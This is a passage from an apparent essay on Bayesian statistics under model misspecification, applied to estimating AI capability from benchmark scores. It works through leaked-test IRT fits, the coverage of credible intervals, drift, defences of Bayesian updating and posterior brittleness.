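Here y is an answer from the real process, p₀(y) is its real probability, and p(y | θ) is its probability under the hypothesis θ. D is zero if the two probabilities match for every answer and positive otherwise. The first term is the same for all hypotheses, so the one with the lowest divergence also has the highest average log-likelihood. The pseudo-true value, θ*, is the value of θ with the lowest divergence. It is the truth if the class contains the truth, and otherwise it is the value whose predictions lose the least log-probability on average compared with the real probabilities.

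Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the hypotheses closest to the real process in this sense. If several hypotheses are equally close, the posterior need not converge. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which it converges to a single point.

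Berk placed strong restrictions on the likelihood and the parameters. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, covered much larger classes of hypotheses, such as regression curves with no fixed formula. They assumed independent answers from one fixed process and added two main conditions. The prior must give enough probability to hypotheses close to the best one. The class must not be too complex, because a very large class contains many poor hypotheses, and one may fit the data well by luck.

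The first condition is not enough by itself. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, constructed an example in which the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the best hypothesis, θ*, and the posterior still fails to concentrate there. For simple, smooth classes with one or a few parameters, the conditions usually hold, and more data make the evaluator more confident in θ*.

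None of these conditions refers to capability, so whether θ* is the quantity the evaluator wants depends on how the class is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a harmless case, in which a regression that wrongly assumes normally distributed errors still finds the right curve. The earlier example of consistent and inconsistent items was also harmless, because the pooled pass rate matched generalized accuracy even though no single success rate described the answers. A leak is usually harmful. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data reduce the influence of a bad prior but generally not the effect of a wrong likelihood.

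### A leaked test with easy and hard items

Suppose that half the items in a test have difficulty −2 and half have difficulty +2. The evaluator knows these difficulties from earlier testing and uses the one-parameter IRT formula, so only the system's ability θ is unknown. The true ability is 0, which means the system would solve 88% of the easy items and 12% of the hard ones. However, 30% of the hard items have leaked, and the system always solves those. Its success rate on hard items is therefore

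0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 = 0.38

In the one-parameter form, the likelihood is highest where the predicted number of solved items equals the actual number. With many items, the fitted ability therefore approaches the solution of

σ(θ + 2) + σ(θ − 2) = 0.88 + 0.38

which is θ* = 1.17. The table compares the success rates.

| | Easy items | Hard items | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the leak (θ = 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
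| Observed, with the leak | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Predicted by the fit (θ* = 1.17) | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

The leak helped only on hard items, but the formula has a single ability parameter, and raising it raises the predictions for easy items too. The best fit therefore gets the total number of successes right but predicts too many on easy items and too few on hard ones.

The divergence is about 0.114 per item at the true ability of 0 and about 0.034 at 1.17. Over 400 items, the difference of 0.08 per item adds up to 32, so the likelihood at 1.17 is typically about e³², or 80 trillion, times the likelihood at the true ability. An evaluator would need an extremely strong prior to offset this.

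An error of 1.17 on the ability scale causes a larger prediction error on tasks of medium difficulty (difficulty 0) than on the mix of items the evaluator used for the fit. On a fresh test with the same mix, the evaluator would expect a score of 0.63 and see 0.50. On fresh items of difficulty 0, the fit predicts a success rate of 0.76, but the actual rate is again 0.50.

The size of the error also depends on which items leaked. If the leak had covered 30% of the easy items instead, the fitted ability would settle near 0.17, because the system would have solved most of those without the leak. An evaluator who knows that 15% of a test has leaked and that the system always solves leaked items therefore still cannot tell how far off the ability estimate is.

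The estimate also depends on the fitting method. Minimising squared errors, as Epoch's 2025 method did, would give an ability of about 1.48 on the same answers. If the formula were correct, both methods would approach the same value. Here their estimates differ however many items the test has, because they weight errors on the easy and hard items differently. The likelihood estimate is lower because the likelihood falls sharply when an outcome was predicted to be very unlikely, and an ability of 1.48 would imply an even smaller chance of failing the easy items, which the system fails 12% of the time. Jewson notes more generally that a few surprising observations can move the pseudo-true value a long way. A few failures on trivial tasks flattened METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 for the same reason.

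### Why credible intervals lose their coverage

A 95% credible interval contains 95% of the posterior probability. An interval has 95% coverage if it would contain the target 95% of the time over many repetitions of the test. If the model class is correct and regular enough, a 95% credible interval has close to 95% coverage on large tests. This is the Bernstein-von Mises theorem, and it is the usual reason for treating a credible interval as a statement about error.

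Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out what happens when the class is wrong. On a large test, the posterior is still approximately normal and still has its centre at the maximum-likelihood estimate, which approaches θ*. But its width can be wrong. For one parameter and n items, the two variances are

posterior variance: 1 / (n × V)

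variance of the estimate over repeated tests: J / (n × V²)

V is the curvature of the divergence at θ*, which measures how quickly the fit gets worse as θ moves away. The posterior's width depends only on V. J is the squared slope of each answer's log-likelihood at θ*, averaged over the real process, and it measures how much individual answers pull the estimate up or down. The second expression is called the sandwich variance because, with several parameters, J sits between two copies of the inverse of V. When the class is correct, J equals V and the two variances are the same.

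Both are easy to calculate for the leaked test. In the one-parameter form, V is the average of p(1 − p), where p is the predicted success rate. That gives 0.039 for easy items and 0.212 for hard ones, with an average of 0.125. J is the average squared gap between the answer, scored 1 or 0, and the prediction. It is 0.111 for easy items and 0.243 for hard ones, with an average of 0.177. For 400 items, the standard deviations are

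posterior: 1 / √(400 × 0.125) = 0.14

repeated tests: √(0.177 / 400) / 0.125 = 0.17

The posterior is too narrow, and its 95% interval contains θ* in only about 90% of repeated tests.

The error in the interval's width is small compared with the error from the leak. The 95% interval typically runs from about 0.90 to 1.45, and the sandwich variance widens it to about 0.84 to 1.50. The true ability is 0, so both intervals almost always miss it. The sandwich variance corrects the interval for θ*, but θ* is not the ability we want to estimate, and the error of 1.17 remains.

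A shorter test would be less misleading. With 20 items, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.63, so a typical 95% interval would just reach the true ability. A longer test only narrows the interval around 1.17, just as it did around the inflated pass rate in the first leak example.

The calculation also depends on what counts as repeating the test. The figure of 0.17 assumes that the evaluator draws new items each time and that each hard item has a 30% chance of having leaked. If the evaluator gives the system the same 400 items again, with the same 60 leaked, the answers to those 60 never vary. The estimate's standard deviation is then only 0.12, and the posterior is too wide. This is the distinction between benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy, applied to an ability estimate.

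Credible intervals can therefore be too narrow or too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a statistician who assumes that data have a variance of 1 when the true variance is σ². The credible interval for the mean is too narrow by a factor of σ if σ is greater than 1, and too wide if σ is less than 1. Coverage can be arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for hierarchical models, the type that HiBayES uses.

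The width can be a serious problem even when there is no bias. In the earlier example with ten trials per item, the estimate of generalized accuracy was right, but its margin of error was so small that a nominal 95% interval would contain the right value only about 54% of the time. A sandwich variance that treats each item's ten answers as one group would fix this interval, because its centre is already right.

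### Two hypotheses that are equally wrong

So far θ* has been a single value. Suppose instead that a safety evaluator assumes a system succeeds at a dangerous task either 20% or 80% of the time, and considers the two hypotheses equally likely. In fact the system succeeds half the time, so both hypotheses are equally far from the truth.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, use these two rates to show what can go wrong. Each success is four times as likely under 0.8 as under 0.2, so it multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 4. Each failure divides them by 4. After any number of trials,

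odds in favour of 0.8 = 4^(successes − failures)

In 100 trials, the number of successes has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. One standard deviation above the mean is 55 successes and 45 failures, which gives odds of 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Odds at least this extreme, in either direction, occur in about 37% of tests. Only about one test in four gives odds of 16 to 1 or less.

More trials make the problem worse. In 10,000 trials, a one-standard-deviation surplus is 5,050 successes against 4,950 failures, and the odds are about 10⁶⁰ to one. The surplus shrinks as a share of the trials, but the odds depend on its absolute size, which grows. If the evaluator kept testing forever, the posterior would keep switching between the hypotheses, with long periods of near-certainty in each. Berk had shown that this kind of failure to converge is possible.

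With a true rate of 0.6, the hypothesis of 0.8 is closer, and the posterior eventually concentrates on it. But Grünwald and van Ommen calculate that after 50 trials there is still about a 10% chance that the data do not favour it. If 0.8 were exactly right, that chance would be negligible. It can therefore take much more data for the posterior to concentrate on the best hypothesis when every hypothesis is false than when one is true.

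We can fix the problem in this example by allowing every rate from 0 to 1. With a uniform prior over those rates, 55 successes in 100 trials give a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 0.64, which is a sensible summary of the evidence.

Scientists seldom have such an easy remedy when they compare whole theories. Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees from DNA had long noticed that Bayesian methods gave implausibly high probabilities to particular trees. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2018) traces this to the same mechanism. When several statistical models are nearly equally wrong, the method tends to give one of them a very high probability and the others very low ones. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents similar overconfidence in prominent applications in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where almost all the probability went to a single model although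 other measures of fit showed no large differences between the models.

AI evaluators face this risk when they assign probabilities to a short list of explanations, such as "this system memorised the test" and "this system did not", each with a simplified account of how the answers arise. A probability of 99.99% for one explanation may mean only that the other fits slightly worse. The same could happen if evaluators assigned probabilities to the alternative curves for METR's time horizon. METR instead compared the curves by how well they predicted task families it had left out, which does not turn small differences in fit into near-certainty.

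### When averaging does worse than the best hypothesis

The standard Bayesian way to predict is to average the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than pick one hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen tested whether such an average soon predicts about as well as the best hypothesis in the class. They used simulated linear regressions, which predict a number from a weighted sum of input variables.

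In their main experiment, the class contained 51 nested sets of equations, using from 0 to 50 input variables. The outcome depended on the first four variables, each with a weight of 0.1. Every equation in the class assumed that the noise had the same variance for all data points. This was true in one version of the experiment. In the other, a fair coin decided whether each point was "easy". All inputs and the outcome of an easy point were exactly zero. The remaining points had twice the noise variance of the first version, so the average noise variance was the same in both versions.

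The best hypothesis was also the same in both cases. It used the four relevant variables with the correct weights, included the correct value for its average error, and had a reasonable prior probability. Standard Bayesian methods performed very well when the noise was equal. With the easy points, the posterior favoured equations with many irrelevant variables, and up to about 100 observations its predictions had about three times the average squared error of the best hypothesis's. The predictions were also overconfident, with larger errors than the posterior implied.

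With enough data, the Bayesian predictions recovered. When Grünwald and van Ommen allowed 100 variables instead of 50, recovery took more data, even though the extra variables were irrelevant and did no harm in the version with equal noise. They infer that the predictions would never recover if the number of variables were unlimited. Their simulations support this but don't prove it.

The easy points cause the trouble even though they lie exactly on the right line. Half the data have no noise, and half have a lot. Each equation in the class has only one noise level, so no single equation can represent this pattern, but a mixture of equations can. All the plausible equations pass close to zero when the inputs are zero, so their average makes a sharp prediction at the easy points. Elsewhere their predictions differ, so the average is spread out. Predictions differ more among equations with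 many variables, so a mixture of those equations matches the real pattern of noise better.

Bayes' rule weights hypotheses by the probability they assigned to the data, and the mixture does very well by that measure. Its total log-loss, the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it assigned to the outcomes, can be lower than that of the best single hypothesis, and exceeds it by at most a small margin that grows only with the logarithm of the sample size. But squared error depends only on the centre of each prediction, and the mixture's centre shifts with the noise in the data. A log-loss close to the best possible guarantees a squared error close to the best possible for any single equation in the class, but not for a mixture of equations.

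Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that this kind of failure can happen only when the class is not convex. A class is convex if every average of its predicted distributions also belongs to the class, so no mixture can outperform the best member. For a single answer, the class of all constant pass rates from 0 to 1 is convex, because an average of pass rates is another pass rate. IRT is not convex, because the average of two logistic curves with different abilities is not a logistic curve.

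The IRT example above does not have this problem. It has one unknown and its log-likelihood has a single peak, so after a few hundred items almost all the posterior probability lies close to 1.17, and the values being mixed are nearly the same. An evaluator who averages over models with more and more ability dimensions, fitted to a few dozen systems, comes closer to the conditions of the experiment. If that evaluator also assumes equal noise everywhere, saturated benchmarks, on which every system scores nearly 100% with little variation, could have the same effect as the easy points.

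Grünwald and van Ommen deliberately chose a difficult example, and they say that how often the effect occurs in practice needs further study. The effect was smaller when the easy points varied slightly around zero instead of lying exactly on it. Several common ways of choosing a model, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data, so the effect is not limited to Bayesian methods. Giving the likelihood less weight than Bayes' rule prescribes removed most of the effect.

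Grünwald and Langford's *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* gives a proof for a less natural case, a constructed problem in which classifiers assign each input to one of two categories. The best available classifier is wrong 20% of the time, but the Bayesian prediction can remain wrong nearly 36% of the time, however much data there is.

Their class contains one good classifier and infinitely many bad ones. The bad ones make mistakes only on hard inputs, while the statistical model assumes that a classifier's error rate is the same on all inputs. In any sample, some bad classifier gets every answer right by luck, and its perfect record outweighs its lower prior probability. It makes mistakes on new data, but by then another bad classifier has a perfect record on the larger sample. The proof needs a prior that declines slowly along the list, so that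 the lucky classifier has enough prior probability to end up with more posterior probability than the good one. Kleijn and van der Vaart's limit on complexity rules out this failure.

### A process that changes while the data accumulate

Drift breaks the assumption that all answers come from one process. Suppose an evaluator tests the same system continuously and assumes a constant success rate. After 2,000 trials, a new harness raises the real rate from 0.4 to 0.8. After 2,000 more trials, the posterior is centred at about 0.60, with a 95% interval of roughly ±0.015, although the system did not have a success rate of 0.60 under either harness.

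With independent answers, the posterior now concentrates on the hypothesis with the lowest average divergence over all past conditions. For a constant pass rate, that is the average of the past rates, weighted by the number of trials under each. The estimate therefore depends on the testing schedule. With 6,000 trials on the old harness and 2,000 on the new one, the estimate would have been 0.50. Two evaluators could observe the same change in the same system and reach different estimates with equal confidence because one tested more before the change.

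The estimate also catches up slowly. After 40,000 trials, 38,000 of them on the new harness, it is about 0.78, and the interval of ±0.004 still excludes 0.80. A typical interval would first include 0.80 after about a million trials. The old data lose influence only as new data dilute them, while the interval keeps shrinking as if all the trials had been run on the same harness.

Fitting each period separately avoids the averaging, but item parameter drift can still look like progress. On the leaked IRT test, the estimated ability of successive systems would rise from 0 to 1.17 as the leak spread to 30% of the hard items, even though every system had a true ability of 0.

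The convergence theorems cover such cases only in part. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 results require independent answers from one fixed process. Ramamoorthi and colleagues extend their results to independent answers from different processes, but call the extension preliminary. The normal approximation in Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2012 paper requires the log-likelihood to be close to a parabola around a fixed θ*, and the posterior to narrow around that point at the usual rate. Neither condition requires independence, but the paper shows how to guarantee the rate only for independent answers from one process. The theorem for hierarchical models lets the closest value change as the sample grows, as long as it approaches a limit.

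*Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) goes furthest beyond independent data. It allows the answers to depend on one another in complicated ways, and it allows every hypothesis to be false. Its example is a random sequence of zeros and ones in which the ones always come in blocks of even length. Predicting the next digit may require knowing where the current block of ones began, however long ago, but each hypothesis uses only a fixed number of previous digits.

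Shalizi's main requirement is that, for each hypothesis, the log-likelihood ratio per observation between the hypothesis and the real process converges as data accumulate. Under further conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the lowest long-run divergence from that process. Those conditions concern how well the prior suits the process, so an evaluator cannot verify them by examining the prior alone. Shalizi admits that one of them is awkward to check.

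A single change of harness meets the main requirement of Shalizi's theorem, because the new conditions eventually dominate the average. Dependence between questions about the same passage can also meet it, if the evaluator keeps drawing passages in the same way. Drift that never settles may fail to meet it. Suppose a judge alternates between a strict version, under which a system passes 40% of the time, and a lenient one, under which it passes 80%, and each version stays in use for twice as many trials as the one before. The overall pass rate then keeps swinging between about 0.53 and 0.67. The posterior moves with it even as its interval narrows, so it never converges, and the theorem does not apply.

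## Whether Bayesian updating is still justified

An evaluator who knows that every hypothesis in the model class is false can still apply Bayes' rule, and the posterior will usually settle on the pseudo-true value. But it isn't obvious that the evaluator has any reason to believe the result.

### The argument from false hypotheses

The case against updating rests on two premises:

1. A posterior probability is a degree of belief that a hypothesis is true.
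2. The evaluator knows that no hypothesis in the model class is true.

If both hold, the evaluator's degree of belief in every hypothesis is zero. But the posterior probabilities add up to one, so they cannot be the evaluator's degrees of belief. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2022) calls this the interpretive problem. Gelman and Shalizi accept the conclusion in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), writing that most statisticians do not believe their models, so their prior belief in the whole class "is not 1 but 0".

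An evaluator might try to allow for the possibility that every hypothesis is wrong by adding a "none of the above" hypothesis with a prior probability of, for example, 1%. Bayes' rule then requires the probability of the observed answers under that hypothesis, which nobody can state. If it is 100 times the probability that the other hypotheses together give to the same answers, the posterior for "none of the above" rises from 1% to about 50%. If it is a hundredth of that probability, the posterior falls to about 0.01%. Over 200 answers, a factor of 100 amounts to a difference of only 2.3% per answer, so a rough guess is useless. Gelman and Shalizi also argue that a catch-all hypothesis would generally change the posterior substantially.

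The premise about what a posterior probability means is easier to question. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* considers two other interpretations. A posterior probability could be the probability that a hypothesis is the closest to the truth of those being considered, or the probability that it would have if one of those hypotheses were true.

The closeness reading fails in the earlier example of an evaluator who considers only success rates of 0.2 and 0.8. After 55 successes in 100 trials, Bayes' rule gives odds of about a million to one in favour of 0.8. But 0.8 is the closer hypothesis whenever the true rate is above 0.5, and with a uniform prior over all rates, the same data make that only 84% probable. An evaluator who treated the million-to-one odds as a belief about closeness would be far too confident. Even the closest hypothesis may also be far from the truth.

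On the other reading, the million-to-one odds are correct, because if the rate had to be 0.2 or 0.8, 55 successes would point overwhelmingly to 0.8. Sprenger (2017), in *Conditional Degree of Belief*, argues that all probabilities in Bayesian inference should be read this way, relative to the supposition that the statistical model holds. Sprenger's *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference* (2020) applies the idea to idealised models in science. This reading makes sense of the calculation and removes the contradiction, but it doesn't explain why an evaluator who rejects the supposition should use the result to guide a decision about a real system.

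### What the evaluator knows

The other premise is sometimes false. Bernardo and Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory* (1994) distinguishes three settings by what the analyst knows. In the M-closed setting, one hypothesis in the class is true. In the M-complete setting, none is true, but the analyst has a full account of how the data arise and uses simpler hypotheses for convenience, perhaps because the full account is too hard to compute with. In the M-open setting, none is true and the analyst has no full account.

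| Setting | Example from benchmark estimation |
|---|---|
| M-closed | A pass rate on items drawn at random from a fixed pool, with one trial each |
| M-complete | A one-ability IRT fit to answers that the evaluator generated from a more complicated simulation |
| M-open | An index or time horizon based on real systems with undisclosed training data |

Estimating the pass rate on random items is still an M-closed problem even if a fifth of the pool has leaked, because the hypotheses cover every rate from 0 to 1 and so include the true one. The argument that updating is unjustified when every hypothesis is false therefore does not apply, although the estimate may be a very poor measure of capability.

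Most published capability estimates are M-open. Ho and colleagues say that their assumption of a single capability is false, and METR's tests show that its logistic curve fits imperfectly. Nobody outside the developers can write down a full account of how training data, harness and grader produced the scores, and the developers may not be able to either. Without that account, an evaluator can only compare simple hypotheses with the data, and can't compute how far each one lies from the full account, as would be possible in an M-complete setting.

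### The argument from coherence

A traditional defence of Bayes' rule is that anyone who updates differently can be led to accept bets that together guarantee a loss. It starts from de Finetti's definition, as the philosopher Titelbaum describes it, that a person's degree of belief in an event is the rate at which they would bet on it.

Suppose an evaluator thinks a system has an even chance of passing a screening test. Before the test, she thinks that if the system passes, there is a 90% chance it can do a certain job, but she plans to be only 70% sure once she sees it pass. She is willing to pay 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the system can do the job, with a refund if it fails the screening. She is also willing to bet 5 cents at even odds that it passes. If it fails, she gets her refund and loses 5 cents on the side bet. If it passes, she wins 5 cents, but she is now willing to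 sell the ticket for 70 cents, 20 cents less than she paid, so she loses 15 cents overall. She could have avoided this guaranteed loss by planning to be 90% sure after a pass, as Bayes' rule requires.

The coherence argument is a good reason to update one's own beliefs by Bayes' rule, but not to update on a likelihood one rejects. After 55 successes in 100 trials, the evaluator with two hypotheses has a posterior that makes more than 650 successes in the system's next 1,000 trials almost certain. She would be foolish to bet on that at a million to one, and if she declines, the posterior does not describe her betting rates. Coherence then requires her to update her real beliefs, which include suspicions about leaks and graders that she left out of the model class.

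Gelman and Shalizi further object that, although conditioning follows from the axioms of probability and Savage's axioms for rational choice, many learning procedures can be derived from axioms. To prefer conditioning, we would need to know that it gives good results, which is the question at issue when no model in the class is true. They also doubt that Savage meant his theory to apply outside artificially simple problems.

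### The posterior as a trade-off

Another defence gives up the claim that any hypothesis is true. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, treat the choice of a posterior as a decision. Let ν be any distribution over the parameter θ that the evaluator might adopt after seeing the data. They give it the cost

cost(ν) = average loss of θ under ν + D(ν, prior)

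The loss measures how badly a value of θ fits the data, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of ν from the prior. A distribution with a low objective value fits the data well and stays close to the prior.

The best choice follows from rewriting the cost. Let Z be the average of e^(−loss) under the prior, and let ν* be the distribution proportional to prior × e^(−loss). Then

cost(ν) = D(ν, ν*) − log Z

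Z does not depend on ν, and the divergence is zero only when ν equals ν*, so ν* minimizes the objective. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood, e^(−loss) is the likelihood and ν* is the ordinary Bayesian posterior.

For example, suppose the evaluator of the system that solved 120 of 200 items considers only rates of 0.5 and 0.6, with equal prior probability. The total log-loss is 4.03 lower for 0.6 than for 0.5. If we measure loss relative to that of 0.6, the sum of expected loss and KL divergence from the prior is 2.01 for keeping the prior and 0.693 for becoming certain of 0.6. Bayes' rule gives 0.6 a probability of 0.982, which brings the sum to its minimum of 0.675.

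Bissiri and colleagues derive the divergence from a requirement that an evaluator who updates on two batches of answers in turn should end up with the same distribution as one who updates on both at once. They prove that, among a broad family of divergences, only Kullback-Leibler satisfies this. The derivation does not require any hypothesis to be true, because its target is the value of θ with the lowest expected loss, which for log-loss is the pseudo-true value. An evaluator can hold prior beliefs about that value and learn about it whether the setting is M-closed or M-open. This answers the statistician Michael Goldstein, whom they quote as finding "no obvious meaning" in a Bayesian analysis with a model known to be false.

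However, the target, which is the parameter that minimises the loss, may not be what the evaluator wants to know. On the leaked IRT test, the best-fitting ability was 1.17 and the true ability was 0, so even a reasonable belief about the best fit would have been about the wrong quantity. Changing the loss also changes the target, so the evaluator has to explain why the parameter that minimises the chosen loss matters.

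The width of the posterior is also hard to justify. Multiplying the loss by a constant w changes the width but leaves the target and the batch property intact. In the example with rates of 0.5 and 0.6, setting w to 0.5 lowers the probability of 0.6 from 0.982 to 0.88. When a hypothesis in the class is true, its likelihood fixes w at 1. Bissiri and colleagues keep w at 1 for log-loss even when the class is false, but in the two-hypothesis example this gives million-to-one odds when the same data support a probability of 84%. Getting 84% would require a w of about 0.12. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that, for losses in general, w must be calibrated against the prior for the posterior to keep its probabilistic meaning. Jewson writes in his review that the posterior remains valid under misspecification if one agrees that the loss assigned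 to a set of beliefs adequately measures how suitable they are. An evaluator who wants a probability that can support a decision has reason to disagree.

### A guarantee about prediction

Bayes' rule also has a guarantee that requires no belief in any hypothesis. Suppose the evaluator predicts each answer by averaging the predictions of all hypotheses, weighted by their current posterior probabilities. Let M be the probability that this mixture gives to the whole sequence of answers x, let Pₖ be the probability that hypothesis k gives to it, and let wₖ be that hypothesis's prior probability. Then

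M(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + … ≥ wₖPₖ(x)

−log M(x) ≤ −log Pₖ(x) − log wₖ

The first line holds because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. The second follows from taking the negative logarithm of both sides. Its left-hand side is the mixture's total log-loss, because the probabilities of successive answers multiply to give the probability of the sequence.

With 100 equally weighted hypotheses, −log wₖ is log 100, or 4.6 nats (a nat is the unit of log-loss with natural logarithms). The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most 4.6 nats, which is less than 0.0005 nats per answer over 10,000 answers. The bound requires no assumptions about where the answers come from, so it holds even if they depend on one another, or if the grader switches back and forth and the posterior never converges.

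*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they reason about, uses this property to defend Bayesian reasoning without assuming that the true environment has nonzero prior probability (realizability). The hypotheses then act like a panel of forecasters, and each one's posterior probability measures how much to trust it.

This is a sound reason to use Bayes' rule to predict the next scores on the same benchmark, if log-loss is the measure that matters and at least one hypothesis predicts well. The bound only compares the mixture with the hypotheses in the class, so if they all predict poorly, the mixture can do just as poorly.

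The bound also does not cover fresh tasks. Suppose that under one hypothesis, nothing has leaked and the system solves 60% of all items. Under another, each benchmark item had a one-in-five chance of leaking, and the system solves every leaked item and half of the rest. Both hypotheses give every sequence of benchmark answers the same probability, so the bound holds whichever is true. On fresh items, however, the first predicts a success rate of 60% and the second 50%. Gelman and Shalizi object more generally that such results concern past performance and reveal nothing about unobserved cases. Once the evaluator adds fresh items to the sequence, the bound covers those too, and the answers begin to favour one hypothesis.

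A low log-loss can also leave plenty of room for error on other measures. Grünwald and Langford prove a limit on how often a Bayesian classifier makes mistakes on a long sequence when the best classifier in its class has an error rate of μ. The limit is the entropy of μ in bits:

H(μ) = −μ log₂ μ − (1 − μ) log₂(1 − μ)

Every mistake adds at least one bit of log-loss, because the classifier gave the right answer a probability of at most one half. A limit on total log-loss therefore also limits the number of mistakes. If the best classifier is wrong 1% of the time, the limit is about 8%. If it is wrong 20% of the time, the limit is 72%, which is higher than the 50% error rate of a coin toss. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes is fine when the goal is low log-loss, but that other goals, such as a small squared error, may require a modified rule.

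### Checking from outside

Gelman and Shalizi claim less for Bayes' rule. They distinguish the Bayesian agent, a fiction often implemented in software, from the scientist who uses the software. The agent is certain that the truth lies in its model class and can learn only by conditioning. The scientist, who lacks that certainty, uses conditioning to work out what follows from a set of assumptions and must test those assumptions by other means. The prior is one of the assumptions, and it makes estimates more stable, as the penalties do in penalised least squares.

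Their main tool is the posterior predictive check, which can test a model without a rival hypothesis. The evaluator draws a parameter value from the posterior, uses it to simulate a set of answers the same size as the real one, and calculates a summary of the simulated answers. The evaluator repeats this many times and compares the simulated summaries with the real one. If the real summary would be very unusual among them, the fitted model is wrong about the feature that the summary measures.

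Whether the check detects a problem depends on which summary the evaluator compares. In the leaked IRT test, again with 200 easy and 200 hard items, the fitted ability is near 1.17, and simulated systems solve about 192 easy items, with a standard deviation of about 3. The real system solved about 176, more than five standard deviations fewer, so the model clearly fails the check. Comparing total scores would have missed the problem, because the fitted ability reproduces the total almost exactly.

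Gelman and Shalizi recommend choosing summaries that are sensitive to the errors that would spoil the conclusion. They borrow the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test, in which passing a check is good evidence only if the model would probably have failed it had the error been present. According to *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019), Gelman regards his Bayesian philosophy as essentially error-statistical, like Mayo's, although Mayo and his co-author Shalizi both have anti-Bayesian preferences.

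No summary of a single pass through the test can reveal uniform contamination. In the example above, where every item had the same one-in-five chance of leaking, the answers are independent with a success rate of 0.6, so streaks, differences between batches and every other summary will look normal. The check does not test whether the success rate on fresh items would also be 0.6.

Some statisticians object that posterior predictive checks have too little power even against errors that affect the data. The evaluator fits the parameters to the same answers used in the check, so the simulated answers tend to resemble the real ones. Gelman and Shalizi reply that these critics still share the goal of being able to reject a statistical model without naming an alternative.

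This is the best of the four defences for AI evaluation, because the evaluator does not have to believe anything false. However, it makes the justification depend on work outside Bayes' rule. Until evaluators test how the score carries over to fresh items, the posterior they report justifies only conclusions about the benchmark, not about capability.

### A larger model class

Gelman and Shalizi cite a Bayesian reply to these objections from the statistician Mark Schervish, who argues that an analyst willing to consider models outside the class should add them to it and recompute the posterior. On this view, someone who suspects a leak or a stricter grader should include hypotheses that allow for it.

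The prediction bound shows how little adding hypotheses can increase log-loss. In the earlier drift example, a system passed 40% of 2,000 trials and then, after a change of harness, 80% of another 2,000. A constant rate of 0.6 has a total log-loss about 345 nats higher than a hypothesis with the right two rates and the right moment of change. Suppose the evaluator considers 4,000 possible moments of change, with 100 possible rates before the change and 100 after, for a total of 40 million hypotheses. An equally weighted mixture of them has a log-loss at most 17.5 nats higher than the best of them, which is far less than the 345 nats added by leaving out the change.

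Enlarging the model class works less well for a uniform leak. The old answers are equally consistent with different values for the share of the test that leaked, so the posterior for capability depends on the prior for that share. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that a prior on such a quantity resolves the problem.

No one can enlarge the model class enough to include every possible model. Gelman and Shalizi report that, however many specifications they think of, there are always others they had not considered and cannot dismiss. Even nonparametric models, which assume no fixed formula, make assumptions such as conditional independence. Their credible intervals may also lose their coverage even when every assumption holds, because the Bernstein-von Mises theorem can fail when there are infinitely many parameters. Jewson warns that a more flexible model may be harder to interpret and still be misspecified.

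### Brittleness

*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) proves that a class that is nearly right does not always give a posterior that is nearly right.

Their simplest example has one observation, the number 0.5, from an unknown distribution between 0 and 1 whose mean the evaluator wants to estimate. In model A, a parameter θ with a uniform prior controls whether the distribution leans towards 0 or towards 1, and the posterior estimate of the mean is 0.5. Model B is the same except in a tiny gap around the observed value, where the density for every θ below 0.999 is a billionth of its value in model A. Narrowing the gap makes the two models as close as we like. But almost every θ in model B makes the observation nearly impossible, so the posterior concentrates on values above 0.999 and the estimated mean moves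 close to 1. A similar change at the other end would move it close to 0.

More data do not help. Suppose the evaluator fixes the prior distribution of any finite number of the unknown distribution's moments (its mean, its mean square, and so on) and leaves the rest of the prior open. Owhadi and colleagues show that, for any number of observations recorded precisely enough, some priors that meet these conditions give a posterior mean close to 0 and others give one close to 1.

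Owhadi and colleagues argue that model B can't be dismissed just because it was designed around the observed value. A sensitivity analysis always looks for the prior that does worst on the actual data, they reply, so this objection would rule out sensitivity analysis altogether. They also deny that such priors are rare accidents, because the number of directions in which the posterior is unstable grows with the data. They add that the posterior would be perfectly stable if every hypothesis gave the data the same probability, but then nobody could learn anything from the data.

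Owhadi and colleagues themselves give a better reply for benchmarks, which is that posteriors are robust when the number of possible outcomes is finite, or when a finite number of parameters describes everything the evaluator is unsure about. Their example is a bag of 102 coins, of which one always lands heads and the others are fair. If a randomly chosen coin lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is the one that always lands heads is about 0.91. Someone who thought there were 100 coins, or that the other coins were slightly biased, would get nearly the same answer. Like a coin toss, a benchmark answer marked right or wrong has only two possible outcomes.

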